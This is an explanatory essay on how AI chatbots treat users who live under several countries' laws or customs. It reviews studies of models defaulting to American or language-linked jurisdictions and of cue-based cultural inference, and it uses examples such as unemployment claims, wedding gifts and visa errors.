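# How AI systems should treat users who move between or belong to several normative communities

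## People who live under more than one set of norms

Many people live under more than one set of rules about how to behave, including migrants and their children, travellers, and families with members in several countries. The law where they live may require one thing while their relatives expect another. When such a person asks an AI system a question, the right answer can depend on whose rules the question concerns, and the person often doesn't say.

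Suppose a nurse from Delhi who lives in Hamburg asks a chatbot, in English, what to give her cousin, who is getting married in Hamburg next month. The chatbot tells her to look up the couple's gift registry and spend 100 to 150 dollars, which would be sound advice for a guest in Ohio. German guests often put banknotes in a card. In the nurse's family, guests give an envelope of cash and add one to the round sum, so 101 euros and never 100, because they consider an amount ending in one lucky. The aunt who will open the envelope expects the Indian custom, even though the nurse's language suggests the American one and her address suggests the German one.

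The nurse belongs to several *normative communities*, groups whose members hold one another to shared rules of conduct, whether legal, religious or customary. Scholars of legal pluralism, the study of how different systems of rules coexist in the same place, start from the premise that people belong to several such communities and consider themselves bound by the norms of each. Berman (2009), in *The New Legal Pluralism*, counts national and city governments among these communities, along with religious and ethnic groups, trade unions and internet chat groups. Berman regards such overlap as historically normal. The Roman Empire, for example, left local laws in force, and medieval Europe had Roman, canon and Germanic law alongside the statutes of its towns.

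*Host law* is the law of the place where a person now lives or is staying, which is German law for the nurse. *Origin custom* means the customs of the place or people that a person or their family came from. These terms leave out German customs and any Indian law that may still apply to the nurse, for example if she owns a flat in Delhi. Advice about conduct usually assumes some community's norms, and that community is the answer's *reference point*. The chatbot's reference point was the United States, although nobody in the story lives there.

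### Four situations

The nurse learned the customs of her country of origin first-hand and the law of her host country as an adult, so she may know the customs far better than the law. Her position also changes over time. In *AI as Relational Translator*, a position paper about first-generation East Asian migrants in Western countries, Xiao and Calvo (2026) object that work on fitting AI to cultures often treats culture as static and overlooks how migrants change. A system that relies on what it learned about the nurse in the year she arrived could be badly wrong about her ten years later.

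Suppose she has a daughter, born in Hamburg. The daughter belongs to a diaspora, a population living away from its ancestral homeland, but she has never migrated. She has lived only under German law, and she knows Indian custom through her parents, perhaps as it was when they left. But she shares her mother's surname. A surname is a *cue*, meaning anything in a conversation from which a system could guess a user's background, and a system that relied on this one would treat the two women alike.

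A traveller on a two-week trip is subject to the host country's laws while there. Local rules on alcohol or medicines apply from arrival at the airport, while the home country usually still governs the traveller's taxes and employment contract. Local customs matter too, mostly as a courtesy to the hosts, and tourists are not expected to adopt them permanently.

A conversation between people in two countries can raise the same difficulty even if neither has moved. A man in Leeds who wants help with a message to his mother-in-law in Osaka needs wording that suits her norms as well as his. Xiao and Calvo propose AI as a go-between for this sort of exchange. In their design, a system that encounters the Japanese phrase for "I'm fine" doesn't assume that nothing is wrong, but treats any cultural reading as a provisional guess and invites the user to confirm it. The design is still a concept and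 has not yet been tested with users.

Official statistics cover only part of this population. The *World Migration Report 2026*, from the UN's International Organization for Migration, puts the number of international migrants at about 304 million by mid-2024, or 3.7% of the world's population. The number was 154 million in 1990, according to *304 million migrants worldwide*, from Germany's statistical office. The office says migrants are counted by country of birth where the data exist, and otherwise by citizenship. The total therefore includes the nurse but not her daughter or the man in Leeds. It also includes people such as a Dane in Norway, who may seldom notice any clash of norms, so it gives only a rough idea of how many people have the nurse's problem.

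### What settles the question

If the nurse loses her job and asks about unemployment insurance, she is asking for a legal fact that doesn't depend on her upbringing. The system needs to know her *jurisdiction*, the country or region whose legal rules apply, which she can usually name in a word. Someone who lives in one country and commutes to a job in another may have to find out which country pays. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, give the example of a model that applies American unemployment insurance rules to a user in Germany without saying so.

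The wedding gift is a matter of social expectation, not law. The right choice depends on how the couple and their families will take the gift, so the nurse's own background does not settle the matter either. If her cousin is marrying a German colleague whose parents are organising the wedding, the German custom may be the safer guide. Like a sensible friend, a chatbot can describe both customs and suggest that she ring another cousin.

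Suppose the nurse's mother is growing frail in Delhi, and the nurse asks whether to bring her to Hamburg to live with the family. Facts matter here, such as whether Germany would give the mother a residence permit, and so do expectations, since the nurse's brothers may have firm views about what a daughter owes. But neither settles the question, which is one of personal value and is for the nurse and her mother to decide. The nurse could not learn what she ought to do even from a perfectly accurate account of what most families from Delhi do, because members of a community can and do depart from its norms.

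Real questions often mix these elements. A system that treats the last question as purely legal will give the nurse only a list of visa requirements, while one that treats it as purely a matter of values may not tell her that her mother needs a visa.

### Inferring, asking and ignoring

A system can *infer* the reference point, guessing it from cues without telling the user. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 1,936 questions whose best answer depends on a fact that earlier conversations reveal only indirectly. In one case, a user who earlier mentioned speaking on a panel of community leaders from Bengaluru asks which of "our banks" pays the best interest. Four models, one each from the Qwen, GPT, Gemini and Claude families, were given the relevant earlier conversation. On average, they fitted their answers to the user's country 83% of the time,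 but to the user's religion only 55% of the time. When the country or religion was stated outright, both figures rose above 99%. The models could evidently use the information, and their failures came mostly from not working it out or not seeing that it mattered. However, LUCid gives each user a single country, so even the 83% figure is little guide to how a model would handle the nurse.

Correctly guessing a user's background can also mislead a model. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models short profiles of 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international poll on moral and social attitudes. The profiles included details such as age, education, continent and immigration status. The researchers compared the models' answers to 55 survey questions with each person's own. For GPT-5.1, the profiles raised the average correlation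 between the two from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of the people, its answers were closer to the typical answers of their demographic group than their own answers were, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The model became slightly more accurate on average by portraying individuals as more typical than they were. This is a particular worry for someone who belongs to two communities and may not be typical of either.

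A system can also ask the user a question before it settles on a reference point. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 requests from five chatbot test datasets, and three models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. The team then had models write follow-up questions, some of them about location or cultural background, and human annotators judged about 76% of a sample to be important. By the team's standard, a good follow-up question must be relevant to the request, and the reply must change the answer. For a request about unemployment insurance, "Which country do you work in?" meets that standard, but "What is your ethnic background?" does not. The models wrote more than nine questions per request on average, and few users would answer that many before getting any help, so a system has to choose which questions to ask.

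To *ignore* is to answer without regard to the user's background, as the chatbot did in the wedding case. This takes the least effort for everybody.

A middle course is the *scoped answer*, which says at the start which country or community it assumes, as in "In Germany, you can claim if...". Wang and Suresh recommend that systems either do this or ask when the relevant location is missing. The nurse can see whether the answer fits her, and she can correct a wrong guess with one more message. The system still has to choose which country to name, so a scoped answer may start from the same guess as one that doesn't state its assumption. Scoped answers also suit some questions better than others. "In Germany" helps at the start of advice on unemployment insurance, but the nurse could find "for a Hindu family" presumptuous at the start of advice about her mother, even if she is Hindu.

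### Why ignoring is not neutral

A system that ignores users' backgrounds gives everyone the same kind of answer, but that answer still depends on the model's own reference point.

Okite and colleagues also put their questions to the four models without any information about the user. The answers fitted the user's country about 10% of the time. A low figure is unsurprising, since a model with no information about a user can hardly be expected to match the right country. It is more revealing that the models mostly answered as though the user lived in the United States or elsewhere in the West, without pointing out the ambiguity or asking about it. Users from other places got advice that did not fit, with no sign that the model had made an assumption about them.

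*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) compared a model's answers on social and political questions with the opinions of people in different countries. The answers were closest to opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and in some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring the answers closer to Russian opinion. On legal questions, though, language can matter a good deal, as Wang and Suresh found when they compared English with Chinese. Malaviya and colleagues saw signs of the same Western lean in the default answers they studied, although their human and AI judges agreed only weakly to moderately about it.

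Switching to another chatbot might not help the nurse either. When Zhong and colleagues left out the profiles, the seven models gave broadly similar answers to the survey, with correlations between models of 0.59 to 0.93. The researchers call the answers a model gives without a profile its "default culture".

### Why studies of national cultures miss these users

Much of the research on AI and culture examines how well a model represents the culture of a given country. This approach treats the nation-state as the natural unit of society, an assumption social scientists call *methodological nationalism*. The migration scholars Andreas Wimmer and Nina Glick Schiller made the best-known case against it in *Methodological nationalism and beyond* (2002) and in a shorter version, *Methodological Nationalism, the Social Sciences, and the Study of Migration* (2003).

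Wimmer and Glick Schiller distinguish three forms of methodological nationalism. Grand theories of modern society left out nationalism. Empirical researchers took national borders as the obvious limits of what they studied. Historians and theorists of the state described its development as though it had happened entirely inside its own territory. The second form, which matters most here, produced what they call the container model of society, in which a single border encloses one culture, one political system, one economy and one social group, and the analysis leaves out anything that crosses that border.

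Migrants seem anomalous in such a model because they live in one container and seem to belong to another. Generations of researchers therefore measured how far immigrants differed from the national average and how quickly they were approaching it. They seldom compared immigrants with natives of similar income or education, and when they did, the immigrants often did better.

Country-by-country tests of AI are poorly suited to people who live under more than one set of norms. Comparing a model's answers with national opinion surveys can show that it leans American, which is useful to know. But a nurse in Germany who lives under both German and Indian norms appears in that comparison only as a small part of the German average. A model could match German and Indian opinion perfectly and still be no help to her in working out which one her question calls for.

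*Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) looks for the container model in the output of language models. It covers nine peoples who live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the Jingpo, who are called Kachin in Myanmar. The researchers asked models yes-or-no questions about each people's ties across the border and separately requested open-ended accounts that touched on the same facts. Models often confirmed a tie when asked directly but wrote an account that treated the people as belonging to one nation. Across all the accounts, including those where the model had not confirmed the tie, this single-nation framing appeared in 10% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 63% of the Chinese answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model. An AI judge scored the accounts and agreed fairly well with annotators recruited for each community. Describing a people is a different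 task from advising a person, but the study suggests that giving a model more facts about the nurse's two countries would not by itself stop it from answering as though she had only one.

Countries still matter. Wimmer and Glick Schiller also warn against the opposite mistake, "extreme fluidism", which is writing as though borders no longer existed. A German office will decide the nurse's unemployment claim under German law, so the country is the right unit for that question. It is a poor unit for the wedding, because two families in the same city may expect quite different things from their guests.

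## Legal questions: when a chatbot takes the user's language for the user's country

People who ask about unemployment insurance often don't name their country, so the model has to assume one or recognize that it is missing. Wang and Suresh tested whether models infer the country from the language of the question. That guess would be right for most people who write in Chinese from Shanghai or in English from Ohio, but it would regularly be wrong for migrants, who may ask in their first language about the rules where they live now.

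### Sixty questions without a country

The test used 60 short prompts, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", about tax, work, benefits, courts and public services. Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese. Four American models (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three Chinese models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat) answered them.

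The researchers also varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a developer can place before a user's message. Each model answered every question with no system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 responses.

One annotator, who was fluent in both languages and didn't know which model wrote each response, labelled every response by the country whose rules it mainly relied on. An answer that listed American federal tax brackets and mentioned the IRS counted as American. An answer that gave both American and Chinese brackets counted as "multiple", and one that only explained that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates counted as "generic". The label "other" covered any single jurisdiction apart from the United States and China, and "none" covered refusals and off-topic answers.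 A second coder relabelled 150 responses and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

Averaging the published figures over the seven models gives these shares, in per cent:

| Instruction | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | English | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| No system prompt | Chinese | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 45 |
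| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 44 |
| Only one answer | English | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Only one answer | Chinese | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

With no system prompt, nearly half of the English answers compared several countries, which at least shows the reader that the rules vary. Only 12% of the Chinese answers did, and about half assumed China. People who wrote in Chinese therefore got a single country's rules about twice as often as people who wrote in English.

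The instruction to give only one answer changed the English results far more than the Chinese ones. The American share of English answers rose to 74.5%, while the Chinese share of Chinese answers reached 53.3%, hardly more than without any instruction. In English, the models had a strong American default that their comparisons and generalities mostly hid. A company that tells its chatbot to give only one answer would remove those comparisons and so choose a country for its customers, probably without meaning to. Asking the models to be helpful and concise did not have this effect.

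Under all three conditions, all seven models leaned towards China in Chinese and towards the United States in English. The developer's country mattered much less. Across the three conditions, the American models assumed the United States in under 1% of their Chinese answers, and the Chinese models assumed China in about 3% of their English ones. The strength of the default varied between models. GPT-5.4 assumed the United States in 25% of its English answers, and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

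Wang and Suresh could not establish the cause. They suggest that in training text, an English phrase such as "income tax" often appears near the names of American agencies, and its Chinese equivalent near the names of agencies of the People's Republic. Human feedback during later training might strengthen the American default, and a provider might add localisation instructions that outsiders can't see. The paired prompts are translations, so their wording also differs slightly. The results therefore show what users writing in each language will encounter, but they don't isolate language as the cause.

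### Languages with many countries

This kind of guess is more likely to be right for Chinese, because most Chinese speakers live in one country, than for Spanish or French, which are spoken in many countries with different laws. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions about facts that vary by place, such as the emergency telephone number and the legal drinking age. They asked the questions in 12 languages, with answers checked for 49 places.

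In the 11 languages other than English, the models gave the American answer to about 50% of the questions on average. Coincidence would account for only 26%, since some countries share an answer with the United States. In the audit of Chinese and English, Chinese questions hardly ever drew American answers, but the two studies counted differently. Wang and Suresh recorded only the main country in each response, whereas Mor-Lan and colleagues counted the American answer wherever it appeared. Most often, in 17.5% of responses, it was added unnecessarily to a correct local answer. In 6.5%, it replaced the local answer entirely. So a question in Indonesian may well get both the Indonesian rule and the American one.

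Among countries that share a language, answers tended to favour the larger ones. Spanish answers favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador, and French answers favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. A woman who has never left Bolivia could therefore get Mexican rules, and a Haitian in Paris might get the right law only because French answers favour France.

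### A Chinese speaker in Germany

Suppose a cook from Chengdu who has worked in Hamburg for four years resigns and asks a chatbot, in Chinese, about unemployment insurance and its coverage. That question is one of the 60 prompts in the audit. If the chatbot behaves as the models did across all 60, it has about an even chance of describing the Chinese scheme.

China pays unemployment insurance only to people who lose their jobs against their will, so a chatbot that accurately applied the Chinese rule would tell the cook that he has no claim. In Germany, someone who resigns can normally still claim after a suspension of up to twelve weeks, if he has paid in for long enough. The cook should also register promptly with the employment agency, because a delay can cost him a week of benefit. If he believes the chatbot, he may never register. He may not notice the mistake, since Chinese speakers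 use the same ordinary term for both countries' schemes and the answer is correct for China.

Asking in English would help him only a little. Nearly half of the English answers were comparisons, which might alert him, but about a quarter would give him American rules. When not told to give only one answer, the models settled on a single country other than the United States or China in about 1% of English answers, and less often in Chinese. Nothing in the prompt points to Germany, so missing it is hardly a failing in itself, but settling on China is.

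How often this happens to real people is unknown. The test prompts were bare noun phrases, and a cook who has just quit would more likely write "I left my job in Hamburg", which identifies the jurisdiction. He could also correct the chatbot in his next message, which the single-turn test did not allow. Wang and Suresh tested only two languages and did not measure users' decisions or losses. They cite a 2026 report in a Canadian business magazine about accountants who had to correct AI tax guidance based on American rules. The report shows that the same sort of mistake has reached clients, although those clients presumably shared a language with the country whose rules they were given.

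### Asking for the country, and what it costs

Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask for a missing location or give a scoped answer, and that it keep strictly to any country the user has named. If it has to answer before it knows the country, it can also briefly compare several. They would let it treat the user's language as a weak clue to the jurisdiction, but never as sufficient evidence.

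Frequent clarifying questions slow a conversation down, and much of the burden would fall on newcomers and international students, who may not know the official terms. Long comparisons of different countries' laws are hard to read. Nobody has yet tested whether these remedies help multilingual users notice when an answer assumes the wrong country.

The cook can easily tell the chatbot that he is in Germany. An answer beginning "In China, ..." would also alert him that it covers the wrong country, and it would not inconvenience a user in Chengdu. Clarifying questions are more of a burden when the user can't easily answer them. The rules on several of the audit's topics, such as public housing and school funding, can depend on the city or federal state as well as the country, and someone who arrived last month may not know which level of government is responsible. Research on clarifying questions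 is relevant to how many a system should ask. But there seems to be a strong case for at least naming the country in any legal answer, since this takes only a phrase.

### Language and cultural answers

Answers about custom also depend on the language of the request, though this is harder to measure. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice, without cultural references, on subjects such as health, business and education. Five small or medium-sized open models answered them in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers translated the answers into English and had another model assign each to one of six cultures. It assigned most of them to the culture associated with the language of the request.

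The judging model had to choose one of the six, so the method may make fairly neutral answers look more culturally specific than they were. The answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also worse, which is more worrying for people who prefer to use their first language. To check whether the judge was just marking Hindi down, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher. An Indian in Hamburg who writes in Hindi may therefore get an answer that is worse as well as more Indian.

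Users can also state where they are from. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separated the effect of that statement from the effect of the language. Three models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, and AI judges scored the advice from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). The comparison that best isolated the effect of language kept a sentence such as "I am from India" and changed only the language around it. In the local language, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave slightly more weight to family and community than in English, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave slightly less, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear change.

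The two shifts were only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale. Because three models were tested, neither shift would quite pass the strictest common correction for multiple comparisons, so the contrast between Claude and Gemini needs to be replicated. Naming the country appeared to shift all three models' advice more than changing the language did, although the baseline for that comparison came only from the United States. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the underlying difference the "explicit–implicit localization gap", meaning that models adapt to a country better when the user names it than when only the language suggests it.

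When a user has ties to two countries, even a true statement like "I am from India" can mislead a chatbot. If the nurse from Delhi says it while asking about German employment law, it could suggest that Indian law applies. "I live in Germany" would be more useful for that question, while a question about a family wedding may call for both statements.

### Where the model turns to a country

Before a language model produces a word, it passes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises an internal numerical representation. Researchers can read off the answer the model would give if it stopped at a given layer, and so see roughly when the answer settles on a country.

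*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) examines models' answers layer by layer, using multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Each option was associated with a particular country, but the questions didn't name one. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, answers typical of the country most associated with the prompt's language became much more common at around layers 22 to 25, just as the model's answers were stabilising. For every country except Algeria, the rise was steepest when the question was in that country's language. Two other models behaved similarly, with more exceptions.

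These observations can't show that the late layers cause the choice. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested for a causal effect in 18 open models, using questions about mythology. The researchers took the internal state produced by a prompt about one culture and inserted it while the model processed a prompt about another. This made little difference in the early layers. In the late layers, at a median of 89% of the way through the model, it made the typical model prefer the first culture's name in about 75% of cases.

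The model thus seems to select a culture late, after representing both. That would explain why models can contain a good deal of information about a country and still leave it out of an answer, and it suggests that developers could change the selection without training the model on new facts. But results for names from mythology may not hold for questions about weddings or wages, and only the observations of Resck and colleagues link the late selection to the language of the prompt.

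### Training for the same answer in every language

Resck and colleagues also tried to remove the effect. In their example, a British user asks an open question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish, even though the system has been told the user is British. They regard this as a plain failure to follow instructions.

Their method, called C-3PO, starts by asking a model the same question in eight languages. The most common answer becomes the target, provided that the model gives it in at least two languages and no other answer ties with it. The researchers then train the model to prefer the target to the other answers in every language. Nobody has to decide which answer is correct, which helps with questions such as what children usually eat as a snack.

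To measure agreement between languages, the researchers adapted a standard statistic, Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of language pairs in which the model gives the same answer, and Pₑ is the share expected to match by chance, given how often the model picks each option. If 60% of pairs match and chance would produce 25%, κ is 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47. A model gets no credit for agreement that comes from always picking option A. In the adapted version, an invalid answer counts as a disagreement with every other answer.

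Training raised κ from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen-2.5-3B, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma-2-27B. Telling the untrained models the user's nationality helped less on average, raising κ to 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62 respectively. The trained models still gave inconsistent answers fairly often, but the improvement carried over to questions without multiple-choice options.

Resck and colleagues point out, however, that agreement between languages is a limited goal, since a model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in every language is consistent but wrong. They therefore also measured how often answers matched the nationality the model had been given. Consistency training did little to improve this. Depending on the model, 42% to 58% of answers matched before training and 43% to 56% afterwards. Llama lost about seven points on this measure and nearly eight on a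 test of knowledge about the countries in its training set, though a softer version of the method recovered most of the loss.

The instructions in this experiment also gave each user exactly one nationality, such as "You are a person from Mexico". That description does not fit a Mexican who has lived in Chicago for twenty years very well. Making her answers agree in English and Spanish does not settle whether they should be Mexican, American or some of each.

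### Should answers adapt to the user?

Many researchers would object to this aim because they think answers should differ between languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes this dispute in medicine. People who build multilingual medical tests for AI usually translate the questions but keep the original answers as correct, so any local difference counts as an error. Critics reply that some local differences are correct. In one case, a scoring system built around American practice marked down a chatbot's advice to Indian women about pregnancy and infant care. It penalized the dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States and the breastfeeding advice for leaving out American federal law.

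Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States which approach they preferred. The anthropologists favoured adaptation. Medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided; American medical staff leaned slightly towards adaptation, but German and Spanish medical staff did not. The survey did not ask patients, and no study that Bui and colleagues reviewed measured which approach leaves users better off.

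Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that answers should adapt to the user's language. As Bui and colleagues note, a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Suppose a woman from Oaxaca now lives in Munich and asks about osteoporosis. A drug works on bone the same way everywhere, but the guideline for assessing her risk should be the one her German doctor will follow. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk tool of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool that includes bone density, gender, age and about 50 other variables. The explanation should be in Spanish if she writes in Spanish, and advice about calcium could mention food she cooks.

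The woman in Munich should get the same medical advice whether she asks in Spanish, German or English, but her sister in Oaxaca should get a partly different answer to the same question. A system can therefore adapt to the user and still give that user the same advice in every language, as long as it has some information about the user's situation.

A chatbot usually knows little about who the user is. Resck and colleagues recommend consistency training only where the user's identity is explicit, and accept that adapting to the language is often appropriate where it isn't. That seems reasonable for questions about snacks or proverbs, where a wrong guess does little harm, but the unemployment case shows why it is risky for legal questions. Resck and colleagues also warn that somebody could use consistency training to impose one culture's answers in every language by replacing the consensus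 with a target of their own.

### When a message mixes two languages

Many bilingual people mix two languages in one conversation or even one sentence, which linguists call *code-switching*. Inferring a user's country from their language then means choosing between two languages.

Models do worse on messages that mix languages. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), which covers 16 language pairs, performance on questions fell by about 11% on average when the languages were mixed. The models' reasoning also contained more unsupported claims.

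The way users mix languages can affect how accurately a model answers. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, compared English sentences containing foreign words with foreign sentences containing English words, while keeping the factual question the same. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, ten models averaged 14.8 for plain English questions. They scored 3.5 points lower when the grammar was English and the inserted words were foreign, and 6.2 points lower when the grammar was foreign and the inserted words were English. The models' internal states also moved closer to the language that supplied the grammar. In a further control, however, the vocabulary determined which language the states were closer to, and the grammar affected how strong that tendency was.

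The second pattern resembles the way many migrants write. The cook in Hamburg might ask his question in Chinese but leave *Arbeitslosengeld*, the name of the German benefit, in German, because that is the word on the form. That one word identifies the jurisdiction far better than the rest of the sentence does. If the Chinese grammar still draws the model towards China, it could fail to use the best clue in the message. Park and colleagues scored facts that are the same in every country, so their results don't show whether this happens. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends mixed-language prompts to bring out regional knowledge, which suggests that the inserted words can sometimes draw the model towards their own region instead.

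Users seldom say what they expect. *OLA* (2026) examined 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English. Only 45 specified the language the user wanted for the answer, and many of those were translation requests. People who leave out even that may well leave out their country too.

Real conversations may also contain less mixing within a sentence than the tests do. In *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026), 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use four languages daily, held two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. They switched languages between messages but rarely within one. English dominated both conversations, but the combined share of messages in the local Creole and Spanish rose from 15% when the topic was university to 24% when it was local food and culture.

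Some of the students switched languages when the subject changed between the two conversations, but none of them changed country. A system that treated each language switch as a change of jurisdiction would be wrong here, while one that treated it as a hint about the subject might be right. The study had 42 participants and used short, assigned topics, so it is only an early indication of how multilingual people write to chatbots.

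### Visas and passports

Travellers face a stricter form of the same problem, because entry rules depend on the passport a person carries. Two incidents from 2025 received wide attention, and the accounts of both come mainly from the travellers' own online posts.

Mark Pollard missed a conference in March after ChatGPT wrongly told him that he needed no visa, according to *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry with a machine-written summary in the OECD's log of AI incidents. The summary places him at an airport in Chile, so he may not have been stopped by an airline. In *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026), a transcript from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), the assistant minister, Matt Thistlethwaite, tells the same story of an Australian stranded in a Chilean airport, without naming him.

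The Spanish influencers Mery Caldass and Alejandro Cid were refused boarding on a flight to Puerto Rico. ARY News' *Spanish couple misses Puerto Rico flight over AI Visa advice* (16 August 2025) reports that they were on their way to a concert. Caldass had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa, and it said no. That was correct, but the answer allegedly left out another requirement. Ata explains in *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral* that Spanish citizens can visit Puerto Rico without a visa but must first obtain an online authorisation called an ESTA.

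The two mistakes are probably of different kinds. The couple asked a narrowly worded question and got an incomplete answer, and knowing their nationality would not have been enough to prevent that. Pollard's case looks more like the cook's, though this is a guess without the exchange itself. Chile admits British and American tourists without a visa but requires one from Australians, so an answer written for the typical English speaker would have been wrong for him.

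Two stories can't show how often such advice fails, but many people now rely on it. Thistlethwaite cited a May 2026 survey of 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30, a third of whom had used AI to plan a trip abroad. He advised checking everything against the government's travel site.

A user's language is an even poorer guide to their nationality than to where they live. Three people could ask in Spanish whether they need a visa for Puerto Rico, which is a US territory. A Spaniard needs an ESTA, as NDTV also noted, a Mexican needs a visa, and an American citizen from Miami needs neither. Knowing where the traveller lives doesn't settle the question either. The nurse in Hamburg, if she still has only her Indian passport, needs a visa for the same trip that her German colleagues can make with an ESTA. A German who is also an Iranian national generally can't use the ESTA system. To answer such questions,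 a chatbot has to ask about every nationality the traveller holds.

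## Guessing one culture from names and conversation

A user's language reveals little about her nationality, but conversations contain many other cues, such as names, mentions of shops and newspapers, and the format of telephone numbers. A chatbot that uses these cues well saves users from having to explain their background with each request. But most tests of this ability are designed to identify a single country from the cues, which is a problem for people who belong to two communities.

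### From a cue to an answer

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built a dataset called CAPRI to find out what models do with such cues. It contains 4,992 short English conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each is about a picture and ends in a question, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. Each conversation has versions for up to ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. For example, the user might mention the shop Fnac in the French version and Flipkart in the Indian one.

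The cues vary in strength over six levels. At the first, the model receives only the question. The second adds a conversation with neutral phrases, such as "an online platform", in place of the cues. At the third level the conversation stops right after one cue, and at the fourth it stops right after two. At the fifth it includes both cues and continues to its natural end. At the sixth, the user states their country directly, as in "I am from France".

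Most of the questions concern units of measurement and currencies. Miao and colleagues chose these because countries standardise them, so there is a right answer, and because adapting them is fairly safe. They asked the models to name the user's country and, as a separate task, to answer the question with a number and a unit, of which only the unit counted. For the second task, they told the models to suit the answer to the user's cultural background, but didn't tell them to work out that background first.

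The models named almost no users' countries correctly without cues, about 80% with one cue, and nearly all with two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. They chose the right unit 30% to 60% of the time with no cues, since Celsius is the right guess in most of the world, but their accuracy on units still lagged well behind once they could name almost every user's country. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama. In their LUCid tests, Okite and colleagues found a similar gap between having information about a user and using it.

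Telling the models to reason in steps helped most. When Miao and colleagues told them to infer the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right unit about as often as they named the right country, or more often. Smaller models also improved, but more of the gap between the two rates remained.

The models' defaults mixed conventions from different places. When asked to name a country without any cues, they usually replied that it was unknown, and otherwise most often guessed the United States. They tended to use metric units, which Americans seldom use, but gave prices in dollars. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so every time.

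A changed answer is also weak evidence that a model has adapted to the user. In another part of the study, models were given pictures of clocks and chose a word for the time of day. The first cue changed one of Gemini's answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so its effect barely depended on the country.

### An oven in Chicago

Miao and colleagues describe the ideal answer with a formula:

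P(y | X) = Σ_B P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

X is the conversation so far, and y is a possible answer, such as one in Celsius. B is the user's background, which the researchers define as the country that best fits the cues. The guess about the user's background is P(B | X), the probability of each background given the conversation. P(y | X, B) is the probability of giving answer y to a user with that background. Σ_B means that the model multiplies the two terms for each country and adds up the results. The formula describes what a good model would do, not necessarily what happens inside a real one.

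This is a sensible way to handle doubt. If the cues fit France and Brazil equally well, the model can answer in Celsius without deciding between them. But a user can also fit two countries because she belongs to both. A probability of 0.6 for India and 0.4 for the United States means that she is probably Indian and otherwise American. It can't mean that she is both, because B can have only one country as its value.

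Suppose a woman who grew up in Pune and now rents a flat in Chicago asks how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake. She has mentioned Flipkart and her Chicago landlord, and the model arrives at the probabilities above. Suppose also that it would answer an Indian user in Celsius 95% of the time and an American user 5% of the time. Then:

P(Celsius | X) = (0.95 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 0.4) = 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59

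The model will probably tell her 180 degrees Celsius. Her landlord's oven has a Fahrenheit dial, and the cake won't bake if she sets it to 180. More information about her background makes this mistake more likely. If she adds that the recipe is her grandmother's, and the probability of an Indian background rises to 0.9, the probability of a Celsius answer rises to 0.86, even though her oven still uses Fahrenheit.

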